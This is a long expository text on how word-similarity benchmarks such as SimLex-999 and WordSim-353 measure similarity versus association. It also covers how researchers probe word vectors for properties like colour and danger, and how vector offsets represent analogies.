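These pairs are typical of the benchmark. Baroni and Lenci (2011), in *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, draw on an earlier classification of the 174 pairs rated above the median. Only 17 were synonyms, and 92 shared a topic but were not synonyms, members of one category, a category and its member, or a whole and its part. Baroni and Lenci also note that the scale merges two judgements. Raters judged both how close two things of one kind are, such as skin and eye, and how much a different kind of link counts, such as the one between bread and butter, and they placed both of these pairs near the middle of the scale.

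MEN (2012) is larger, with 3,000 pairs, and its raters were explicitly asked to judge relatedness. They compared each pair with 50 others instead of rating it on a numerical scale. A pair's score is the number of times raters chose it as the more related of the two. The words come from a collection of labelled images, so most of them name concrete things.

By 2012, one of the best neural models, trained only on text, did nearly as well as a typical person on WordSim-353. Its scores had a correlation of 0.713 with the average human ratings. Two human raters agreed with each other at only 0.611 on average, but comparing these figures is slightly unfair to the humans, because individual quirks cancel out in an average and the model had to match only the average. When Hill and colleagues compared single raters with the average of the others, the correlation was 0.756. Either word vectors had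 almost solved similarity, or the test was measuring something easier.

### SimLex-999

Hill and colleagues suspected the second and built SimLex-999 to find out. They took 900 pairs from a database of some 72,000, which was made by asking people for the first related word that came to mind when they read a cue. They then added 99 random pairs with no known association. Nine tenths of the pairs are therefore associated to some degree, and the rater has to decide whether they are also similar. The set contains 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs.

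The 500 raters were native English speakers living in the United States. They first read examples explaining that cup and mug are synonyms, alligator and crocodile are near-synonyms, and car and tyre are related but not very similar. Each person then rated 119 pairs with a slider. Hill and colleagues discarded 99 raters who failed a check question or disagreed too much with everyone else, which must have raised the agreement somewhat. Agreement between two raters averaged 0.67.

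The ratings separate similarity from association quite well. Student and pupil got 9.40 out of 10. Attention and awareness got 8.73, although few people who read one word think of the other. Smart and dumb, which are strongly associated, got 0.60. Hill and colleagues also had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex instructions, and the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.73 for pairs that earlier researchers had classed as similar, but at only 0.38 for pairs classed as merely related. The word pairs were the same both times, so much of what a benchmark measures depends on its instructions.

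The models did much worse on SimLex-999, with correlations from 0.098 to 0.414. Word2vec scored highest after training on about a billion words of Wikipedia, and the lowest score came from the model that had reportedly reached 0.713 on WordSim-353. When LSA and word2vec were trained on the same 150 million words of news, LSA did better than word2vec on MEN but clearly worse on SimLex-999.

Hill and colleagues then looked separately at the 333 most strongly associated pairs. These still range from near-synonyms (vanish and disappear, 9.80) to opposites (shrink and grow, 0.23), but every neural model they tried did worse on them than on the full set. They attribute this to the models picking up association instead of similarity, since words like coffee and cup often occur together. Training word2vec on grammatically linked words helped, especially on the strongly associated pairs. Narrowing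 the window from ten words to two made almost no difference to word2vec, and LSA did slightly better with the wider window. These window results count against the common view that narrow windows capture similarity, or at least suggest that the effect is smaller than lists of nearest neighbours make it look.

### Which relations the vectors track

Association covers many relations, and Baroni and Lenci built a benchmark called BLESS to tell them apart. It contains 200 concrete nouns, half of them for living things, each with lists of words in five relations. For "alligator", "lizard" is another member of the same class, "animal" is a broader category, "mouth" is a part, "aquatic" is an attribute and "swim" is an associated event. Random nouns, adjectives and verbs serve as controls. Researchers can use the lists to check whether a model tends to place words for members of the same class, such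 as "lizard", or words for parts, such as "mouth", closer to the noun. Two models may be equally good at telling related words from random ones but favour different relations, which a single correlation would not show.

Baroni and Lenci supplied the labels in BLESS, however, and a cosine between two new words has no such label. Their sources also show how text affects which words count as related. They took many of the events for elephants, including "hunt" and "kill", from text on the web. Writers often mention these events in connection with elephants, but they are hardly typical properties of the animal.

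Brown, Yee and colleagues, in *Investigating the Extent to which Distributional Semantics Models Capture a Broad Range*, compared cosines with 19 sets of human ratings, most of which each covered a single named relation. They trained eight kinds of model (a positive PMI table, GloVe and six variants of word2vec) on 1.9 billion words from Wikipedia and film subtitles. The results differed widely between relations.

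| What people rated | Example | How well cosines matched |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of nouns (WordSim-353 subset) | journey, voyage | up to almost 0.75 |
| Similarity of use | apple, peach | up to almost 0.75 |
| Similarity of nouns (SimLex-999) | cup, mug | up to about 0.5 |
| Action and its usual instrument | stir, spoon | GloVe about as good as on SimLex nouns |
| Event and the people in it | wedding, bride | fairly well |
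| Event and the things in it | birthday, food | poorly |
| Similarity of verbs | reply, respond | about 0.30 to 0.35 for the best all-round model |
| Same colour | puck, spider | weakly |
| Same shape | softball, grapefruit | about 0.25 at best |

The high figure for use is less impressive than it looks, because the vectors may be capturing overall similarity rather than use in particular. Apples and peaches have the same use, since people eat both, but they are also alike in most other ways. The first pair Brown and colleagues found with a similar use and little else in common was birdcage and doghouse, which tied for 57th place.

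The colour ratings are a fairer test because things that match in colour, such as a lemon and a taxi, are unlikely to match in use, shape or handling. The correlations for colour were weak but mostly better than chance, perhaps because "black" sometimes appears near both "puck" and "spider". The cosine therefore reflects shared colour slightly, but not enough to rely on when choosing things by colour.

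Birthday and food fail for a different reason. Raters gave the pair almost the maximum score because a birthday party nearly always has food. But most food has nothing to do with birthdays, so the words appear in rather different contexts and have a low cosine. Restaurant and chair fail for the same reason, as do forest and stick. Cemetery and gravestone do much better because each word strongly suggests the other. Raters also put most of the event and thing pairs near the top of the scale, which makes their order hard for any model to match. The low cosines are a problem for common-sense reasoning, which constantly has to infer the ordinary things in a situation, even though those things also appear in many other situations.

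The best model for similarity was word2vec, while GloVe took the first ten places on the other relations. Brown and colleagues trace part of the difference to the context vectors, which word2vec normally discards and GloVe adds to its word vectors. Adding them raises the cosine of words that occur near each other, which helps with associated words such as "wedding" and "bride" but not with similar words such as "cup" and "mug".

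### Opposites

"Hot" and "cold" both occur near "water", "weather" and "tap", so their vectors are close. Whether that is a mistake depends on the benchmark. Raters for WordSim-353 were instructed to count opposites as similar because they belong to the same domain, whereas SimLex-999 ranks opposites among the least similar pairs. A high cosine between opposites therefore raises a model's score on WordSim-353 and lowers it on SimLex-999. Brown and colleagues removed opposites from both their sets of verb ratings, but the models still did badly on verbs. Common verbs such as "make" and "take" contributed to the poor results because they mean little by themselves in phrases like "make a comment".

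The WordSim view has some merit. Hot and cold are both temperatures, and anything that can be one can usually be the other. They differ only in their place on a scale, so by a count of shared properties they are very similar. But that one difference is what matters to someone about to touch a stove. Opposites are perhaps the clearest case where two words are very similar overall but acting on that similarity would be a bad idea.

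### Criticisms and defences

Faruqui and colleagues collected the objections to these benchmarks in 2016 and concluded that relying on them was unsustainable. Their first complaint is that similarity is subjective and easily confused with relatedness. SimLex-999 separates the two, but Faruqui and colleagues doubt that anyone has established which one word vectors should capture. Even researchers who agree on the distinction draw it differently. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescale two benchmarks to run from 0 to 1. Breakfast and dinner score 0.94 for similarity in one benchmark, where they count as similar because both are meals. They score only 0.15 in SimLex-999, because one meal can't stand in for the other.

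Another objection is that the benchmarks give a word pair one score even when a word in it has several meanings. In WordSim-353, bank and money get 8.5, which is right only for the financial kind of bank. A model that has also learned about river banks may score lower because it covers both meanings.

Word frequency also distorts similarity scores. Faruqui and colleagues cite a finding that a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours have an average frequency rank of about 1,000 × r^0.17, where r is the word's own rank. That average is about 2,200 for the 100th most common word and about 4,800 for the 10,000th. Because common words tend to have common neighbours, part of the cosine similarity between two words reflects how often people use them rather than what they mean.

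The benchmarks are also small, averaging about 780 pairs across the ten that Faruqui and colleagues list. They have no separate portion for tuning, so researchers who adjust a model until its score goes up are fitting it to the test. Some published improvements on the smaller benchmarks were not statistically significant.

The choice of pairs can inflate a score too. Hill and colleagues noticed that the low-rated pairs in RG-65 are not even associated, so a model can do well there without telling similarity from association. If half the pairs in a benchmark were near-synonyms and half were unrelated, a model that could tell the halves apart but ordered the pairs within each half at random would have an expected ρ of 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in rank lies between the halves. In SimLex-999 only 99 pairs are unassociated, and a model that could do nothing except put those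 99 at the bottom would get at most about 0.27. The subset of the 333 most associated pairs leaves out the easiest distinctions, so part of the drop in scores there would probably occur even if association didn't distract the models at all.

The most serious objection to word-similarity benchmarks is that their scores poorly predict how useful a model will be for other tasks. Faruqui and colleagues report no strong correlation between a model's similarity score and its usefulness for classifying texts, parsing sentences or detecting sentiment, and *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) repeats the point. *Just Rank* (2022) raises the same objection and proposes a ranking test that uses only highly similar pairs. Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing vectors on the task they will be used for.

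Defenders reply that the tests are fast and need few resources, and that researchers need some general check on vectors before building them into a particular system. Hill and colleagues add that judging similarity is demanding and can require rich knowledge of the things compared, and that thesauruses and translation systems need it directly. Xiao and colleagues supply some evidence that the distinction between similarity and association matters in practice. In their study of topic models, which are programs that sort the words of a document collection into themes, themes made of associated words worked better for grouping documents by subject, while themes made of similar words worked better for finding documents through synonyms. Too much of either quality hurt the other task. Brown and colleagues consider the ratings valuable in themselves, because psychologists choosing words for an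 experiment often need an estimate of how related people will find them.

These are good reasons to keep the benchmarks, and researchers still use them. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) evaluates static vectors on SimLex-999, WordSim-353, MEN and RG-65, though it acknowledges their limits and adds other measures, such as whether the vector for "decide" leads to the one for "decision". But none of the defences is about common-sense reasoning. Faruqui and colleagues recommend testing vectors on the task they will be used for, so vectors meant for common-sense reasoning should be tested on it.

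### Where scores stand now

SimLex-999 was meant to leave room for improvement, and language models have made most of that improvement. Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gave GPT-4 almost the same instructions as the human raters and had it rate each pair with a number. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating, which is at least as high as a typical rater's correlation with the other raters. On SimVerb-3500, a similar benchmark for verbs, GPT-4 reached 0.81, slightly below the human level. The SimLex ratings had been public for years, so some of them may have been in GPT-4's training data.

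The model made familiar mistakes. On average, it rated opposite verbs about 2.5 points more similar than people did, and some of its largest errors on SimLex-999 were on pairs like "wife" and "husband" or "north" and "south".

Cosine-based scores have also improved. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven text-embedding models, which are neural networks that turn a passage of any length into a single vector, mainly for use in search. The models scored higher when a short prompt such as "meaning:" came before the word. One model's score rose from −0.07 on bare words to 0.59 with a prompt, so a low score can reflect how a researcher presents the word as well as what the model has learned. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports 0.77 for vectors taken from inside a language model, using a rank correlation between the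 vectors instead of the cosine.

| | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Best text-embedding model on each test, with a prompt | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Vectors from a language model | 0.77 | | |
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.86 | | |

The gains are largest on SimLex-999, which suggests that newer models are better at separating similarity from association. However, the gains don't always extend to other datasets. In Ranjan's tests, one of OpenAI's text-embedding models scored 0.57 on SimLex-999 from bare words. Xiao and colleagues tested the same model, also on single words, using 659 pairs that people had rated separately for similarity and relatedness. It scored 0.35 for similarity and 0.18 for relatedness.

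### What a perfect score would leave open

A text file listing the 999 average human ratings would get a perfect score on SimLex-999. Word vectors are much better than such a file because they also produce sensible similarity scores for words that nobody has rated. But even vectors whose cosines matched human ratings for every pair of English words would place "lemon" nearer to "lime" than to "taxi", including when the question is about colour and the taxi is yellow.

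Raters for RG-65, WordSim-353, MEN and SimLex-999 judge pairs of words without having to name a property the two things share or specify how the words are connected. A rater thinking of teeth and another thinking of skin would both give alligator and crocodile a high rating. In WordSim-353, telephone and communication get 7.5, almost the same as movie and theater, although a telephone is a means of communicating and a theater is a place to see a movie. Because the items are word pairs and never descriptions of events, the benchmarks don't test judgments about what is possible.

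The colour ratings that Brown and colleagues used come closer, because the raters had one property in mind. As Brown and colleagues remark, people would answer "how similar are puck and spider?" very differently if the question were about colour. The cosine is the same number for both questions, so its poor match with the colour ratings doesn't settle whether the vectors for "puck" and "spider" record that both are black.

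## Whether word vectors record the properties that things share

When people compare two things, the answer depends on which features they have in mind. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, turned this into a formula that credits two things for the features they share and penalises them for the features that only one of them has:

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the sets of features of a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B the features that only a has, and B − A the features that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features matters, and θ, α and β are non-negative weights.

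Suppose a lemon is a sour, juicy, yellow fruit, a lime is a sour, juicy, green fruit, and a taxi is a yellow vehicle with wheels that people hire. If every feature counts as 1, θ is 1, and α and β are both ½, then lemon and lime score 3 − ½ − ½ = 2, while lemon and taxi score 1 − 1½ − 1½ = −2. If only colour counts, the order reverses, because lemon and lime score 0 − ½ − ½ = −1, while lemon and taxi score 1.

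The formula also allows similarity to depend on the order of comparison. Tversky found that people would rather say North Korea is like China than that China is like North Korea. They know more about China, so they credit it with more features that North Korea lacks. If β is smaller than α, those features reduce similarity less when North Korea is the subject of the comparison. Similarity judgments also depend on the other options. People asked which country was most like Austria tended to choose Sweden from a list of Sweden, Poland and Hungary, but Hungary when Norway replaced Poland. In the 1970s the first list divided most naturally by politics and the second by geography.

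*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) discusses critics' conclusion from such findings that two things have no single degree of similarity if the weight of a feature varies with the context and the task. The cosine between two word vectors still gives a single score, and nobody can recover from that score the separate ways in which the two things are alike or different.

### Missing from the score or missing from the vector

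Two word vectors can have a low cosine even when both record the same property. In the toy table of raw counts, lemon and taxi had a cosine of only 0.04, but both had a 2 in the column for "yellow".

Real word vectors have no labelled columns, so researchers train a classifier to look for the property. A typical one, logistic regression, computes

P(yellow | x) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is a word's vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is the function that word2vec uses to turn any number into a probability. The researcher supplies some words for yellow things and some for things that aren't yellow, and the program adjusts w and b until the first group gets high probabilities and the second gets low ones. In the toy table, a weight of 4 on the last column, zero on the others, and b = −4 would do. Lemon and taxi would each get a probability of 0.98 and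 lime would get 0.02.

The researcher then tests the classifier on words that were not in its training data. If it can pick out the words for yellow things, something in their vectors must correlate with being yellow. Unlike cosine similarity, the classifier can weight the dimensions differently for each property.

Researchers usually score the answers with the F-score, 2PR / (P + R). P is the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, and R is the share of the true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1, but a useless one can score above 0. If a tenth of the words have the property, answering "yes" every time gives P = 0.1 and R = 1, for an F-score of 0.18. If two thirds have it, the same strategy scores 0.8.

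### Categories and colours

Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues (2015), in *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?*, applied this method to 541 nouns for concrete things. They took the properties of each noun from a set of feature norms, which psychologists make by asking people to list the properties of things. They chose 20 properties that each applied to at least 25 of the nouns. Seven were categories, such as fruit or weapon, and 13 were attributes, such as yellow, large or dangerous. They left out attributes that coincide with a category, since a classifier that recognises birds will also find the things with feathers.

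With word2vec vectors, the classifiers' average F-score was 0.78 for categories and 0.34 for attributes. A version of word2vec that uses grammatically linked words as contexts did slightly better on attributes (0.37) and worse on categories (0.73). With ordinary word2vec, the F-score was 0.86 for being a fruit and 0.72 for being a weapon, but 0.45 for being dangerous, 0.40 for being large, 0.21 for being yellow and 0.19 for being white. An average attribute applied to 61 of the 541 nouns, so answering "yes" every time would score about 0.20. The classifiers therefore found some information about danger and size in the vectors, but probably very little about whether things are white or yellow.

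Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that categories are easy because each one combines many attributes. Animals, for example, have legs and mouths, make sounds and can die, and weak evidence of each in the text may add up to a clear signal. White things have little in common except being white. To check this explanation, they found, for each property, the five others in the norms that applied to the most similar sets of things. The average correlation with those five was 0.62 for categories but only 0.32 for attributes.

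Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, covered far more properties. They used norms from Cambridge with 597 usable concepts and trained a separate classifier for each of 775 features, such as "has whiskers" and "is for weddings". They scored how well each classifier reproduced the norms, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Rubinstein and colleagues. They mainly compared features that people perceive with their senses to those about category or function.

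Perceptual features fitted worse in two of the three sets of vectors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in medians was roughly 8 to 24 percentage points for GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, and 7 to 21 for word2vec. The interval included zero for GloVe vectors trained on a smaller collection. Fit also varied a lot within each group. The perceptual features "is juicy" and "is hard" fitted fairly well, while "is roasted" and "is for weddings", which are functional features in the norms, fitted badly.

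The same features tended to be difficult for GloVe and word2vec, with a correlation of 0.83 between their scores. Lucy and Gauthier offer two explanations. Text may lack some kinds of information, in which case any method that learns from contexts will miss them. Or the norms may be incomplete, because people write down only the properties that occur to them. Someone describing a falcon may write that it is a bird without adding that it is an animal. A classifier that correctly labels the falcon an animal would then be scored as wrong.

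### When a classifier learns the category instead

A high score can also mislead. If most of the yellow things in a training set are fruit and most of the others are tools, a classifier could do well by recognising fruit. It would then label limes as yellow and taxis as not yellow. Many properties are typical of one kind of thing, as beaks are of birds, so it is often hard to tell whether a classifier has detected the property or only the kind.

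Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, designed an experiment to test whether word vectors contain a specific property or only reflect general likeness. They averaged the word2vec vectors of known examples of a property and counted the words nearest to that average, by cosine, as having the property too. They then compared this method with classifiers. If both succeed, general likeness may be enough to explain the result. If only the classifiers succeed, the vectors probably contain the property itself. If neither succeeds, the property may be missing from the vectors.

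They also needed better examples. They worked out some answers by logic (food almost never has wheels) and asked online workers about others, rather than assuming that a property is false whenever nobody mentioned it. They looked for words that resemble the positive examples but lack the property, such as "sled" when the property is having wheels. The table gives their F-scores. The last column shows the F-score for answering "yes" to every word, calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

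| Property | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Neural network (better of two runs) | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Found in seas | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Dangerous | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
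| Yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens had predicted that vectors would capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours or materials. Texts about dangerous things of any kind should mention injuries, warnings and escapes. Being yellow, by contrast, has very little effect on what happens to a lemon. The results for danger, red and yellow broadly agree with this prediction.

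The individual answers for danger are more persuasive than the score. The neighbour method mostly found weapons and labelled no animals as dangerous. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous, but not the giraffe or the zebra. They also labelled methamphetamine and cocaine as dangerous, though both words are far from the average of the dangerous things, and the neural network correctly labelled an imitation pistol as not dangerous. General similarity can't easily explain these answers, since a rhinoceros is more like a giraffe than like cocaine.

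Contrary to the prediction, the properties "black" and "made of wood" had high classifier scores and low neighbour scores. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to the choice of examples. Many of the things not made of wood were animals and food, so a classifier could do well by separating furniture from them. Many of the black things were animals. The comparison with neighbours was meant to catch such shortcuts, but it missed them in these two cases because a classifier can learn a boundary between categories that no single average captures.

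The gap between danger and colour is also smaller than it looks. Nearly two thirds of the words in the danger set were positive examples, so the score of 0.88 is only 0.11 higher than answering "yes" every time would get. For yellow, with 24 positive and 68 negative examples, the difference is 0.23. This doesn't show that word2vec captures yellow better than danger, because scores are harder to improve as they approach 1, and a few yellow fruits could account for much of the gain. But the scores alone are weak evidence that word2vec records danger and not colour.

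Another way to prevent shortcuts is to ask about the difference between two things. Alicia Krebs, Alessandro Lenci and Denis Paperno organised a competition to test this, SemEval-2018 Task 10. Each item has two words and a possible attribute, such as "kidney", "bone" and "urine", and a program has to decide whether the attribute applies to the first word but not the second. Knowing that the two things are alike helps little, because the answer depends on how they differ. Twenty-one teams entered, and the best program had an F-score of 0.75. But a program can still solve some of the items by association. "Urine" often appears in texts about kidneys and seldom in texts about bones, so a program could answer that item correctly by comparing the cosine of "urine" and "kidney" with that of "urine" and "bone".

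### What people leave unwritten

Reporting bias may partly explain why colours are hard to find in word vectors. In *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) used counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006 to measure how far the frequency of things in writing differs from their frequency in the world. They also report how often Knext, a program that extracts general claims about the world from text, learned a relevant claim.

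| What people did | Count in web text (rounded) | Times Knext learned it (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke | 11.6 million | 372,000 |
| Laughed | 3.9 million | 179,000 |
| Murdered | 2.8 million | 17,000 |
| Inhaled | 985,000 | 5,600 |
| Breathed | 725,000 | 41,000 |
| Blinked | 391,000 | 22,000 |
| Was late | 369,000 | 31,000 |
| Exhaled | 169,000 | 4,100 |
| Was on time | 24,000 | 14 |

A reader who took these counts literally would conclude that murder is seven times as common as blinking, that people breathe in nearly six times as often as they breathe out, and that they are late 15 times for every time they are punctual. Knext did better on some of these, producing more claims about breathing than about murder. It did much worse on punctuality, with 14 claims about people being punctual and more than 31,000 about people being late.

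Reporting bias probably harms word vectors less than these counts suggest. PMI adjusts for how common each word is, so it matters little that "blinked" is rare, as long as it tends to appear near words like "eyes". Bias in which properties of a thing people mention does more damage. If people write "yellow" beside "lemon" only when the colour is worth remarking on, PMI will underestimate the connection. The random draws in word2vec make this worse, because they push down the product for any pair of words that seldom appear together. The vectors then treat a property that people leave unmentioned much like one that the thing lacks. This is one reason researchers have tried adding images to word vectors.

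Besides reporting bias, the low scores could also arise because a classifier can miss information that the vectors contain. A vector has 300 numbers, and a training set may contain only a few dozen yellow things. With so few examples, many different sets of weights fit the training words perfectly, but most of them are useless for new words. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, demonstrated this with ratings of things on scales such as danger and cost. For each set of ratings, they found a direction in the vectors that matched it perfectly. They still found a perfect match every time after shuffling the ratings.

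### Semantic projection

It is possible to look for a property without training on any examples. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, build a scale from opposites. For danger, they take the GloVe vectors for "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening", subtract the vectors for "safe", "harmless" and "calm" in all nine combinations, and average the nine differences. The result is a direction d. The position of a word with vector a on the danger scale is

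a · d / |d|

which is the length of a's shadow on the line. A dolphin and an alligator should fall close together on a size scale and far apart on a danger scale.

The subtraction is essential because "dangerous" and "safe" both occur in discussions of danger, so their vectors have a lot in common. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share. Across all of Grand and colleagues' experiments, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06 when they used only one end of each scale and 0.47 when they used both.

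They ran 52 experiments, each pairing a category with a feature, such as animals with size or cities with danger. In each one, 25 people rated the members of the category, usually about 50 of them, by moving a slider between the two ends of the scale. These are the results for animals:

| Feature of animals | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Wetness | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.67 |
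| Danger | 0.60 |
| Speed | 0.36 |
| Intelligence | 0.08 |
| Weight | 0.07 |
| Loudness | −0.08 |

The correlations for danger were also high in several other categories, at 0.79 for weather, 0.72 for mythological creatures and 0.71 for cities, but only 0.38 for sports. The correlation for the cost of cities was slightly negative. Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the failures, because the average ratings from one half of the raters typically had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the other half. When Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extreme items from the experiments that had worked, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the successes weren't due just to a few obvious cases. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items.

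The program ordered animals by size fairly well using vectors learned from text, without being given any ratings. This is a good reason not to take a low cosine as evidence that the information is absent. The result also complicates the idea that text lacks perceptual information, since size is something people see. Grand and colleagues suggest that whether text captures a property may depend on how consistently people put it into words, as well as on which sense it belongs to.

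It is odd, however, that the vectors order animals better by size than by weight. Big animals are generally heavy, so vectors that can order animals by size contain most of what is needed to order them by weight. The problem may be the words used for the ends of the weight scale, since "heavy" also describes rain, traffic and music, and "light" also refers to lamps. If so, the poor result for weight is only weak evidence that the vectors lack information about it.

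Erk and Apidianaki tried to repair bad scales by combining the opposites with human ratings of some of the words. They measured how often a scale put a pair of things in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. GloVe scales made from opposites alone were right 64% of the time, and the combined scales were right 80% of the time. Accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for the worst fifth of the original scales and by less than 2 points for the best fifth. For example, accuracy at ordering animals by intelligence rose from 48% to 79%.

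These figures probably overstate the improvement. Most of the comparisons are between a new word and a word used to fit the scale. If the fitted words are already in the right order, a program that placed every new word in the middle would get about three quarters of those comparisons right without using any information about the new words. The error in the predicted ratings is a better guide. The median squared error was 0.7, compared with about 1 for guessing the average every time, so the ratings helped modestly with new words.

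Semantic projection also has limits that better scales won't remove. Someone has to choose the feature and name its two ends, but a feature such as yellow has no opposite. Grand and colleagues think colour might need a representation with more than one dimension, but they didn't test one. Each correlation also compares only members of one category. Ordering animals by danger and, separately, weather by danger doesn't show that a tiger and a tornado are placed sensibly relative to each other. Recognising that a wasp and a bread knife can both hurt you requires comparisons across categories. Sommerauer and Fokkens's experiment, which included both a rhinoceros and cocaine, comes closer to testing this.

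### One vector with a mask for each respect

Instead of searching finished vectors for a property, researchers can build vectors for the purpose. Kteich, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings*, start from a familiar complaint, that the vector for "banana" is close to those of other fruits but not to those of other yellow things. They call a respect in which things can be compared, such as colour, taste or location, a facet. Earlier researchers had learned several separate vectors for each concept, one per facet. Kteich and colleagues learn a single vector and a set of masks that emphasise some of its numbers and play down others:

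masked vector = (c ⊙ m) / |c ⊙ m|

Here c is the concept's vector, m is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the toy table, a mask of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) keeps only the "yellow" column. The masked vectors for lemon and taxi are then identical, so their cosine rises from 0.04 to 1.

In a real vector, nobody knows which numbers to keep, so the program learns the masks from examples. Kteich and colleagues took 109,000 concept-property pairs from ChatGPT and prompted it for more examples that linked properties to facets, such as "yellow" to colour. They added facts from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense statements. They then trained three copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on this data to produce the concept vectors, the property vectors and the masks.

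The masks helped the program judge whether a concept has a property. On the harder test, where both the concepts and the properties were new, the F-score rose from 0.60 to 0.67 on one set of norms and from 0.53 to 0.63 on another. When only the concepts were new, the score rose less, from 0.82 to 0.86 and from 0.68 to 0.70.

Kteich and colleagues also made a puzzle similar to the lemon and taxi problem. The program gets ten concepts and has to find the three that share a property, without being told the property. The three always come from different categories, and the other seven have no recorded properties in common. A random guess has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. To solve the puzzle, they grouped the masks into ten facets, looked for a cluster of three concepts under each facet, and kept the clearest cluster.

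| Shared property | Solved with ordinary vectors | Solved with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Used for cooking | 59% | 93% |
| Lives in water | 33% | 83% |
| Flies | 23% | 77% |
| Edible | 23% | 67% |
| Sharp | 33% | 67% |
| Worn on feet | 18% | 54% |
| Produces noise | 13% | 48% |
| Hot | 7% | 40% |
| Used by children | 8% | 17% |
| Dangerous | 9% | 13% |

Average success across the ten properties rose from 23% to 56%. The improvement came from applying the masks when comparing concepts. When the program used masks only during training and then compared whole vectors, success was 24%, because overall similarity still depended mostly on category.

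Danger looked like the most promising property in the classifier and projection experiments, but it has the worst results here, perhaps partly because this puzzle doesn't name the property. A classifier learns from examples of dangerous things, and a projection uses the words "dangerous" and "safe", but here the program has to pick out danger from everything else that three things might share. None of the ten properties is a colour, so the puzzle doesn't test whether the masks could pair a lemon with a taxi because both are yellow.

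The benefits were smaller in practical use. In a task that involved labeling people and things mentioned in sentences with any of about 10,000 types, grouping the types once by overall similarity gave an F-score of 50.8 out of 100, and grouping them separately under each facet gave 51.3. The masks also depend on knowledge from outside the contexts of words, because ChatGPT and ConceptNet supplied the properties and the facets. The improvement is therefore evidence that a vector can represent several kinds of similarity at once, but it doesn't establish that word2vec or GloVe had already learned them from text.

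## Relations as differences between word vectors

Semantic projection makes a scale of danger by subtracting the vectors for words like "safe" from the vectors for words like "dangerous". Subtraction might also capture a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. If "Paris" minus "France" pointed in the same direction as "Beijing" minus "China", that direction could represent "capital of".

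### The parallelogram

The idea of representing a relation as a difference between vectors is 40 years older than word2vec. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, trace it to the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson, who in 1973 represented animals as points in a space with few dimensions, where similar animals lay close together. Adding the vector from rat to pig to the position of goat gives the fourth corner of a parallelogram, and the answer to "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" is the animal nearest that corner.

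This worked well for animals, but few people used it until 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on word2vec vectors. In the famous example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The result was a surprise because nobody had trained word2vec on analogies.

In general, the problem is "a is to a\* as b is to what?", and the answer is the word x whose vector maximises

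cos(x, a\* − a + b)

The difference a\* − a is the vector offset. Researchers call the rule 3CosAdd, because when all the vectors have length 1 it ranks words in the same order as

cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

So the answer to the king problem is a word that is close to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". The rule uses three ordinary similarity scores and does not refer to a relation.

### Why contexts can produce parallel offsets

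*Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph* (2017) includes the example "bear is to hiker as shark is to what?" Suppose only four kinds of context matter: woods, sea, predator and tourist. The vector for "bear" is then roughly woods + predator, "hiker" is woods + tourist, and "shark" is sea + predator. In hiker − bear + shark, woods and predator cancel, which leaves sea + tourist. The nearest word might be "surfer".

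A PMI table shows what has to hold for this to work. Subtracting one row from another gives ratios like those in GloVe's ice and steam example. For each context word c, the entry is

PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [ P(c | queen) / P(c | king) ]

If "she" is 20 times as likely near "queen" as near "king", and also 20 times as likely near "woman" as near "man", the two offsets have the same entry for "she". "Throne" might be about as likely near "queen" as near "king", and equally rare near "woman" and "man", so its entry is zero in both offsets. The offsets are parallel if the ratios match for every context word, or if their logarithms all differ by the same factor.

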